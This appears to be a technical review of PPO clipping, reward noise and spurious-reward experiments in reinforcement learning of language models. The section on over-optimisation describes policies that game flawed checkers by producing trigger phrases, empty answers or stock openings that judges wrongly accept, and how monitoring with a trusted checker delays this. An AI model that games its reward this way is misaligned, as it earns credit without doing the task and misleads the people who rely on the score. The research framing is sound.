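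Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, make fairly mild assumptions. There are finitely many situations and actions, rewards are bounded, and the action probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters. The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps would still add up to an unlimited distance. Under these conditions, the smallest expected squared gradient in the first n iterations is of the order

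(sum of squared learning rates) / (sum of learning rates) + estimation bias

If the learning rate falls as 1/√n, the first term falls roughly as log(n)/√n. The second term comes from biased advantages and sampling, and more iterations do not remove it.

In the main inequality of the proof, the clip range appears only as √(1 + ε), in a term that becomes negligible as the learning rate shrinks. Halving ε from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers this factor by about 4%. The proof also contains a constant that grows roughly as 1/ε for small clip ranges, but the final rate absorbs it. Jin and colleagues also show that PPO and a plain policy gradient have rates of the same order, apart from a factor equal to the number of gradient steps per batch, but PPO takes all of those steps on one batch. This supports the idea that PPO's advantage is that it improves more per sample.

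Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) analyse this reuse in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. They treat the first gradient step of an iteration as an ordinary policy gradient step and the later ones as extra steps that need no new data but become less accurate. They prove that the error in the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance between the current and old parameters.

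The benefit of reusing a batch depends on the learning rate. Engineers rarely know the best value, and if they set the rate far too low, extra steps on the same batch make up for it. With exact gradients, halving a small learning rate doubles the best number of steps per batch. If the learning rate is already right, extra steps can slow convergence.

For PPO with sampled data, Döring and colleagues assume bounded rewards, advantage estimates with limited bias, and a gradient of log π that is bounded and changes smoothly. With the best number of passes over each batch, the leading term of their bound on the squared gradient is proportional to

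1 / √(C · ε)

where C is the number of iterations. Halving the clip range makes this term 41% larger, so it takes twice as many iterations to reach the same value. Two further terms, from sampling noise and biased advantages, do not shrink with more iterations.

A narrower range makes the bound worse because it can exclude more samples. If the average of |r − 1| is 0.02, at most 10% of the ratios can differ from 1 by more than 0.2, but up to 20% can differ by more than 0.1. The analysis probably overstates this effect because it removes the gradient whenever a ratio leaves the interval, whereas PPO keeps the gradient when it would bring the ratio back. The team also warns that the constants in the proof are huge and useful only for understanding the structure of the problem.

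Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, published in October 2026, use PPO's actual clipping rule and include the training of the value function, also called the critic. As the policy changes, the critic's target moves, and the critic's errors in turn affect the policy. If the learning rates and the allowed KL divergence shrink on a suitable schedule and the batches grow, the average squared gradient and the critic's error both fall at least as fast as

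1 / T^(2/5)

where T is the total number of gradient steps. Halving the error bound therefore takes about 5.7 times as many gradient steps and 11 times as many newly collected episodes.

This result needs stronger assumptions. The critic must be able to represent the true values, and its training problem must be well behaved. The policy must also keep the probability of every relevant action above some minimum. In a language model with 151,936 tokens, that minimum cannot exceed 1/151,936, and the bound contains the square of the minimum's inverse unless one can verify a smaller limit on the ratios. Finally, the proof assumes, rather than derives from clipping, that the average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a limit κ, for example because training on the batch stops early.

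The clip range enters through an error term proportional to

κ × (1 + 1/ε)²

For a fixed κ, changing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies this term by about 3.4. Su and colleagues conclude that a smaller clip range is not automatically more cautious, since it can distort the gradient without keeping the policy closer to the old one. They add that this is only an upper bound, so the actual distortion may not grow in the same way. In practice, a narrower range may also reduce κ, a benefit the formula leaves out.

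The clip range matters less in this bound when episodes are long. A second error term, from the policy's drift from the data, is proportional to κ × (1 + √H)², where H is the number of actions in an episode. For a 500-token answer and ε = 0.2, this term is about 15 times as large as the clipping term. Widening the clip range shrinks only the clipping term, while reducing the KL divergence shrinks both.

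But the gradient can also be small when the policy is bad. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and takes the better one with probability p. The gradient with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Judged by the size of its gradient, a policy that rarely takes the better action is therefore nearly converged.

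In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues prove that a variant of PPO converges to the best policy. The variant first computes improved action probabilities directly, then trains a wide two-layer network to reproduce them. After T iterations, the expected reward of the best policy so far is within order 1/√T of the optimum, and the clip range changes only the constant factor. The proof assumes that the network can represent the value of every action under any policy. For a simpler version without neural networks, Huang and colleagues assume exact advantages and require every action to appear infinitely often in every situation. A policy whose entropy has collapsed may never meet that requirement in a run of realistic length, because it rarely samples other actions.

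## Noisy rewards and the case for small updates

According to Premise 5, slower learning is an acceptable tradeoff for stability when rewards are noisy. Smaller steps are mathematically justified if the errors are random. But clipping does not measure how noisy the rewards are, and small steps give little protection against an error that recurs whenever the policy gives the same kind of answer.

### Kinds of reward error

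A random error depends only on chance and on whether the answer is right. For example, an overloaded computer may occasionally make a correct program fail its tests. The policy cannot learn to cause or avoid such errors.

Automatic checkers also tend to err in one direction. A false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects. For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key contains "1/2". A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model that judged answers to the same problems had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of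 33.6%.

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or opening words. If the error is a false positive and the policy can produce that feature, training can reinforce the feature. For example, some language-model judges accept a single colon as a correct answer, so a policy trained with them can earn reward without solving the problem.

### The best step under random noise

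McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) make a clear argument for small updates in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, which analyzes how large a step to take when the gradient is only an estimate. Moving along the true gradient gives an improvement proportional to the step size, but overshooting causes a loss proportional to the step size squared. Noise adds to this loss by moving the parameters in useless directions.

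Let x be the step size as a fraction of the best step without noise, and let R be the gradient's noise relative to its signal. As a fraction of the most that a noiseless step could gain, the expected improvement is

2x − (1 + R) · x²

The improvement is highest at x = 1/(1 + R), where it also equals 1/(1 + R). The table shows the case of R = 4.

| Step size (best noiseless step = 1) | Expected improvement |
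|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 |

The best step is one fifth the size of the best noiseless step. Using the noiseless step makes the policy worse on average, and the expected loss is three times what that step would have gained with a perfect gradient. Any step more than twice the best size makes the policy worse on average.

In their experiments with plain gradient descent on an image classifier, the best learning rate followed this formula. With Adam, the optimiser PPO normally uses, the best rate also rose as larger batches reduced the noise, but usually more slowly, so the exact figure of one fifth does not carry over to PPO. The general pattern did hold in reinforcement learning, including on seven Atari games and for a PPO policy that played the video game Dota 2.

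McCandlish and colleagues also found that noise typically grows relative to the signal during training, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. The right update size therefore changes during a run. Their analysis covers only one update at a time and assumes that the estimated gradient is right on average, so it accounts for random error but not for a reward that consistently favours the wrong answers.

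### Whether clipping supplies this caution

An algorithm would have to estimate R to choose the best step, and clipping does not estimate it. With ε = 0.2, a sample loses its gradient at the same probability ratio whether R is 0.1 or 40, so clipping limits well-founded updates as well as mistaken ones.

Clipping does help in one way, by spreading a large change over several iterations, each with new data. If ratios stop at 1.2, the probability of the earlier action that earns 0 or 8 with equal chance needs at least four iterations to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With one sample per batch, the action would have to earn 8 four times in a row, which has a 1 in 16 chance. A smaller learning rate, or fewer passes over each batch, gives similar protection.

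Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a less obvious effect. Suppose that noise reverses the rewards of a whole group of answers with probability q, so that every advantage in the group changes sign. Averaged over these reversals, a token's objective is

(1 − 2q) × clipped objective − q · |A| · d

where d is the distance from the ratio to the clipping interval, and is zero inside it. For a good token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the clipped objective is flat at 1.2. With q = 0.2, the average objective slopes back towards the interval, with a fifth of the ordinary gradient. Noise and clipping together therefore pull extreme ratios back. But this holds only on average over many reversals, and in any one batch the group's rewards are either reversed or not.

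Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that when gradient steps are much smaller than the clip range and the data is fresh, clipping changes neither the average direction nor the speed of learning, to a first approximation.

Larger batches attack the noise itself. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, R is inversely proportional to the batch size. Starting from R = 4, larger batches give these results:

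| Batch size | R | Best step | Improvement per step | Improvement per unit of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4× | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 16× | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Small batches with small steps use data most efficiently, while large batches need fewer gradient steps. Premise 5 is too simple even for random error, because an engineer with plenty of data can average out the noise and take large steps.

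The larger batch helps only if the step size grows with it. When Plesner and colleagues raised the minibatch from 96 answers to 768 while training Qwen3 8B on programming problems with clean rewards, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.845. Each iteration produced 768 answers, so the change cut the gradient steps per iteration from eight to one, apparently at the same learning rate. This was a single run, but it shows how a larger batch can reduce how much the model learns.

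### Correcting the reward

Instead of taking smaller steps, an engineer can try to correct the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study a checker that accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ+ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ−. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ− on average, and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

With exact rewards, J is 1. If ρ+ is 0.1 and ρ− is 0.2, the signal shrinks to 0.7 of its full size. The effect on learning can be larger than 30% because R depends on squared quantities. If the gradient's noise stays the same, R rises from 4 to about 8.2, and the best possible improvement per step falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

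The correction replaces each observed reward with

(observed reward − ρ+) / J

At these flip rates, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14, so that on average right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The correction needs estimates of both flip rates, which the team got by running the checker on answers known to be right or wrong.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested this mainly with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. They used the same pair of flip rates for all questions and did not clip. On GSM8K, flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 lowered the final accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 74.3% to 69.4%, and the correction brought it back up to 71.2%. With a real reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%.

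In this set-up, the correction makes updates larger. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the subtraction of ρ+ and leaves only the division by J. Every advantage therefore grows by a factor of 1/J, which is 1.43 for J = 0.7. Signal and noise both grow by this same factor, so R does not improve.

It is not obvious why this should raise accuracy, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The larger advantages do, however, weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% when trained with corrected noisy rewards, compared with 65.7% when trained with clean rewards. The team suggests that the correction acts as regularisation. Larger advantages might also have improved the clean run, and multiplying the clean advantages by the same factor would test this.

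### Correction with and without clipping

El Mansouri and colleagues tested whether clipping can replace the correction by training Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps with four clipping rules. The PPO rule clips ratios to the range 0.8 to 1.2, the DAPO rule to 0.8 to 1.28, and the tight rule to 0.9 to 1.15. Each rule also has a third setting, probably the dual-clip constant, which is 3 for PPO, 10 for DAPO and 2 for the tight rule. The table shows the final accuracy on clean rewards in percent.

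| Flip rates (ρ+, ρ−) | Clipping | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | none | 51.30 | 58.01 | +6.71 |
| | DAPO | 57.40 | 59.64 | +2.24 |
| | PPO | 56.95 | 60.95 | +4.00 |
| | tight | 50.29 | 51.35 | +1.06 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | none | 47.04 | 52.78 | +5.74 |
| | DAPO | 52.80 | 57.75 | +4.95 |
| | PPO | 53.79 | 58.81 | +5.02 |
| | tight | 43.59 | 44.35 | +0.76 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | none | 41.77 | 47.40 | +5.63 |
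| | DAPO | 47.75 | 54.77 | +7.02 |
| | PPO | 48.52 | 56.18 | +7.66 |
| | tight | 34.36 | 33.13 | −1.23 |

The correction helped without clipping and with both the PPO and DAPO clip ranges. Ordinary clipping helped about as much as the correction. On uncorrected rewards, the PPO and DAPO ranges raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points over no clipping. The best result at every noise level combined the PPO range with the correction. Clipping therefore has some value in noisy training, but it might help just as much with clean rewards, which the comparison did not test.

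The tight rule tests premise 5 most directly. It trailed the PPO rule by 6.7 points at the lowest noise level, 10.2 at the middle one and 14.2 at the highest. This gap should have shrunk as noise increased if a narrower clip range were better for noisier rewards. The tight rule also did worse than no clipping at every noise level and suppressed most of the benefit of the correction.

A run of 50 steps mostly measures learning speed, so tight clipping might catch up in a longer run. The experiments used one fixed random seed, so differences of a point or two may be chance. But the gap between the tight rule and the PPO rule is large and grows steadily as the noise increases.

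### When noise only slows learning

Rad and colleagues ask whether reward noise changes only the rate of learning or also its fate, meaning the performance that the policy eventually reaches. They follow p, the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their model of GRPO, with one right and one wrong way to answer, p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

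Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Only J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, however weak the signal is. If J is zero, the policy drifts randomly, and if J is negative, it learns incorrect behaviour. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with exact rewards but approaches the same end point.

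They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 gradient steps, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
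| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the end point is less certain because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues do not claim to know where those runs would have finished.

The two settings with J = 0.3 show that false positives can harm training more than false negatives at the same J. The equation offers an explanation. GRPO divides by σ, which is small when a checker rewards few answers, so each reward counts for more. For a question the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. The theory predicts that false negatives slow the last improvements more late in training, but these runs were far from that stage.

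Plesner and colleagues found that a model could tolerate considerable noise within an ordinary training run. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems using GRPO, with a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.28 and no KL penalty. At each step, they reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups. The score is roughly the share of tests passed, averaged over two late evaluations. The untrained model scored 0.487.

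| Groups reversed | Score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

With up to 20% noise, the loss was less than one percentage point. But the validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise also never removed the penalty for answers without a code block, so part of the reward was always reliable.

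The harm from a checker's mistakes also depends on how they are distributed, so the error rate alone can't predict it. When the team reversed the rewards for 10% of individual answers, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they did so for 10% of whole groups and 0.884 without noise. Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, but the other 90% of groups stay intact and outweigh it. With 16 answers per group, reversing individual answers at the same rate damages the comparisons in about 81% of groups.

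### When noise changes the outcome

With a KL penalty to the reference policy, noisy rewards can lower final performance as well as slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for GRPO, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their model. Noise reduces the reward signal to a fraction J of its original strength but leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and the penalty has a weight of β = 0.2. The best policy solves it 94% of the time with exact rewards but only 58% with J = 0.5, and longer training does not raise that rate.

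This effect depends heavily on β. El Mansouri and colleagues used β = 0.01, for which the same calculation gives over 99.9% even at J = 0.1. The limited length of training is therefore a more likely cause of the lower scores in their noisy runs. The difference may not matter to an engineer with a fixed training budget, since a policy that learns too slowly also ends up worse.

The effect of noise also depends on the model being trained. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4 on competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B ended 27 points below its noiseless result, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for 30% of the questions, although the theory predicts only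 slower learning at the corresponding J of 0.4.

Some reward errors are systematic rather than random. If an answer key contains mistakes that the model itself tends to make, the model is rewarded for the same wrong answer every time the question appears. In one study in the review, replacing 10% of the labels with such answers lowered the average score across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A correction based on flip rates did not help, even when it used the true rates.

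Gupta and Joshi conclude from these results that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical.

### Over-optimisation and exploitable errors

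Before automatic checkers became common, researchers already knew that policies could exploit reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In over-optimisation, the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall. The Qwen3 run by Qi and colleagues fits this pattern, since its later checkpoints earned more reward but did worse on AlpacaEval.

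Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced test execution with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They did only one run per judge and did not identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

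Egashira and colleagues tested what makes a checker's errors exploitable, in controlled experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. They trained models on arithmetic tasks and planted false positives in the checker. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. It stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because its advantage over an honest attempt was too small. The harm depended on this advantage and on how often the model produced the trigger before training.

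Policies also find errors that nobody planted. In another study in the review, a policy was trained against a language-model judge until 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". In a third study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted. The policies settled on these within about 170 steps.

### Why small steps delay exploitation

Suppose a judge accepts any answer that begins with a certain phrase, and the policy starts 0.1% of its answers this way. Its other answers are right 40% of the time, so the phrase raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 1. If the ratio of the phrase's decisive token reaches the upper clipping limit in every iteration and goes no further, the phrase becomes common after this many iterations:

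| Upper limit | Iterations until half of all answers use the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1.28 | 26 |
| 1.2 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 66 |

A narrower clip range delays the phrase's takeover but does not prevent it, because the phrase is rewarded every time and each new batch reinforces the error. The lucky action, by contrast, could rise to a probability of 0.9 only by being lucky repeatedly.

A smaller learning rate also delays the takeover, but it slows the learning of real skills too. Halving it roughly doubles both the time until the policy exploits the judge and the time the policy needs to learn the task. Clipping holds back rare actions most, so it can delay an exploit that starts out rare more than it delays improvements to common behaviour. It can also delay the learning of a rare but correct method in the same way.

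With larger batches, the policy can learn the exploit sooner. A batch of 512 answers has a 40% chance of containing the phrase at least once, and a batch of 4,096 has a 98% chance. The larger batch also gives a more accurate estimate of the phrase's advantage. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, this lower noise justifies a larger step, but here the step moves the policy towards the exploit.

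The closest experimental evidence comes from training models on rewards they generate themselves. The most common answer in a group of the model's answers is treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them share is rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that on large training sets, every self-generated reward in one study eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Stabilising techniques delayed the collapse but could not correct wrong answers that the model gave consistently. These experiments did not isolate the effect of the clip range or the step size.

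A delay is still useful if an engineer regularly tests the policy against a trusted measure in the meantime, because they can then stop training before the exploit takes over, or repair the judge. These tests may have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments, using a trusted checker at every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

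Repairing the judge removes the reward for the exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers searched for meaningless tokens that the judges accepted, then trained the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in the original runs. A new search still found tokens that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

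## What clipping does when rewards are random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a coin flip deciding whether each answer's reward was 1 or 0. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so training on them should not improve the model on average if clipping only limits the size of updates. The researchers suspected that clipping caused the gain, but other teams have disputed this.

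### The average update without clipping

If four answers earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite coin flips are equally likely and reverse every sign, so each answer's advantage averages zero, whatever the answer contains. Without clipping, a token's gradient is A·∇r, and because the advantage is independent of the answer,

average of A·∇r = (average of A) × (average of ∇r) = 0

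The proof requires that an answer's coin flip has not already influenced the current policy. Shao and colleagues met this condition by going through each batch only once, in eight gradient steps. On a second pass, the policy would already have learned from the same coin flips, so the average might not be zero.

Updates that average zero can still change a policy's behaviour, as Mao and colleagues point out in their study of random rewards. Suppose a policy takes one action with probability 0.9, and noise is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of that action by 0.5. The probability becomes 0.94 or 0.85, which averages slightly less than 0.9. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, with two actions, small unclipped noise raises entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability above 0.824, and lowers it otherwise. The effect is proportional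 to the square of the step size, so it is small for any one step but can add up over many.

### How clipping breaks the balance

Outside the interval, clipping removes the gradient from only one side, so answers with lucky coin flips and answers with unlucky ones no longer cancel out. Shao and colleagues derive the average gradient in each case:

| Ratio | Lucky answers | Unlucky answers | Average gradient |
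|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | push up | no gradient | +μ·∇r |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | push up | push down | 0 |
| above 1.2 | no gradient | push down | −μ·∇r |

Here μ is half the average absolute advantage, or about 0.48 for a fair coin and groups of 16 answers. So, on average, clipping pulls extreme ratios back towards the interval. Plesner and colleagues found the same effect with partly reversed rewards.

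Clipping favours the old policy, and it also favours likely tokens because the interval's width is proportional to the old probability. A token that starts at 0.02 has an interval from 0.016 to 0.024, so clipping pulls it down once it has gained more than 0.004. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only pull it up.

To see how this produces drift, suppose a policy has two actions with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and noise is equally likely to move the log-odds either way. Two effects favour the common action. First, the rare action reaches its upper limit of 0.18 after a move of 0.22, but its lower limit of 0.12 only after a move of 0.26. Second, the gradient contains the probability ratio r as a factor, so the pull back into this range is about 40% stronger just above the upper limit than just below the lower one.

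Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) observed this bias in an experiment with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation, but this cannot explain the drift by itself, because the average advantage stays at zero when rewards are coin flips.

### Why a mathematics model might benefit

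Increasing a model's confidence helps only if its most common behaviour works well. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

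If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. When the team made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. In a critique of such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat a better prompt before anyone credits it with improving a model's reasoning.

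Other models had no habit worth strengthening. Llama models and the OLMo-2 base model wrote no code. A version of OLMo-2 trained on example answers wrote code 98% of the time, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers in words. Random rewards improved these models little or not at all, and some got worse.

Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, when answers earned a reward with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 questions in a batch would have had any nonzero advantages. When no answer earned a reward, the model did not change.

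To test whether clipping was responsible, Shao and colleagues disabled it in three ways: removing it from the code, enlarging the minibatch to include the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to a single minibatch. The last two leave one gradient step per batch, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. Accuracy rose by about 21 points with clipping, but showed no reliable improvement in 650 steps without it.

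This supports their explanation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The runs with one step per batch made only an eighth as many gradient steps, which could itself explain why their accuracy stayed flat. The runs with clipping removed from the code had the usual number of steps, but their results varied widely between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy, so clipping was not necessary for a large gain. The paper's first version, from June 2025, called the mechanism a conjecture and left the details to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents the clipping bias as the explanation.

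### Leaked test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which used GRPO with the same coin-flip reward, offers a different explanation. It reports evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen common test questions in its training data, so random rewards might help the model recall answers rather than solve problems. To rule out recall, the team generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards brought steady gains beyond what the starting model could do.

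Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this account. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. But the model stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, so it had not merely memorised final answers.

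*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is weak evidence of a leak, because a model can also start answering correctly for other reasons, such as using code more often.

Leaked questions and clipping bias could both contribute. If a model already gives a memorised answer a high probability, clipping would favour that answer as it does any other likely behaviour.

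### Conflicting attempts to reproduce the gain

Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, do not clip. RLOO is a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, and REBEL fits changes in the answers' log probabilities to differences in their rewards. Both raised accuracy when rewards were correct and left it roughly flat when rewards were random. PPO and GRPO, which do clip, changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

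Their experiment, according to Chen and colleagues, used a different set of training problems from the original, limited answers to 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and cut the learning rate to a fifth. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

Chen and colleagues copied the original settings more closely, except that their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, almost the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported. They also tried clip ranges of 0.15 and 0.1. Some runs failed, but the successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the clip range.

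| Study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | rose by about 21 points | no reliable gain, but some runs rose |
| Oertell and colleagues | rose or fell, depending on the seed | flat, using other algorithms |
| Chen and colleagues | some runs rose, others failed | often rose |

Results vary so much between seeds that a handful of runs per setting cannot reliably show whether clipping helps. The table suggests that random rewards can produce large changes in either direction, and that a single successful run is poor evidence of an average gain.

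### How large the clipping bias can be

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that the bias is too small to matter. For an activation rate of 0.1% and answers of 4,096 tokens, the average size of the unclipped objective is at least 17 times the average size of the correction that the upper limit makes to it. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

This comparison leaves out the signs, so it does not settle the question. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that partly cancels from one step to the next, whereas a bias accumulates in one direction. Over n steps, noise grows roughly as √n and a bias as n. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore equal the accumulated noise after about 17² ≈ 290 gradient steps, and a run of 300 iterations with eight steps each has 2,400. The true bias may be much smaller, since the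 calculation gives only an upper limit on the correction. The calculation also makes the strong simplification of using the network's learning rate as the step size for each token's log probability.

Their own explanation of the gains is that strong models write fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward by accident. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct answers would have received in total with a perfect checker, minus what they actually receive. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the average damage is

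c × (G − c) / G

In a group of 16, the damage is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which may explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less. But the damage equals the total advantage under a perfect checker. Subtracting it from that total leaves zero on average for every model, so the argument can explain greater stability but not an average improvement.

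Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen-Math models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, and so did QwQ-32B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, although it may have seen the same test questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that leaked questions cannot explain the effect. Their evidence is limited, because QwQ-32B was built on a Qwen model by the same developer. They are also inconsistent about Llama, describing the family as uncontaminated in one place and the distilled model's base and teacher as contaminated in another.

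Even if clipping gives no useful signal, an engineer might want it to keep training stable. Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

### Gains when clipping never acts

Mao and colleagues used random rewards to test what a model can learn without being told which answers are right. They trained many checkpoints of OLMo-2, from different points in its original training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Some models improved even in the runs where no ratio left the clipping interval, so clipping cannot have caused those gains. Finding ε = 0.2 among a paper's parameters is therefore not evidence that clipping influenced the result.

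These runs also included a small term meant to keep the policy near the reference policy. Its gradient may not average to zero, because the software never sampled the least likely tokens. The term contains no information about correct answers, but it could have caused some systematic drift.

In another experiment, the team trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of OLMo-2's general pretraining, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more mathematics. The table shows average gains over 16 runs, in percentage points.

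| Source of the answers | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference. When both were trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint already had abilities it did not fully use, and that some random updates happened to make them easier to use.

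The prompt mattered too. A still later checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, reached up to 68.5% when the training questions were random tokens but the prompt asked it to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. With random tokens alone, it never exceeded 23%. Using new problems and meaningless questions rules out memorized answers as the explanation, but the model may still have been familiar with this type of problem, because OLMo-2's later training included similar arithmetic.

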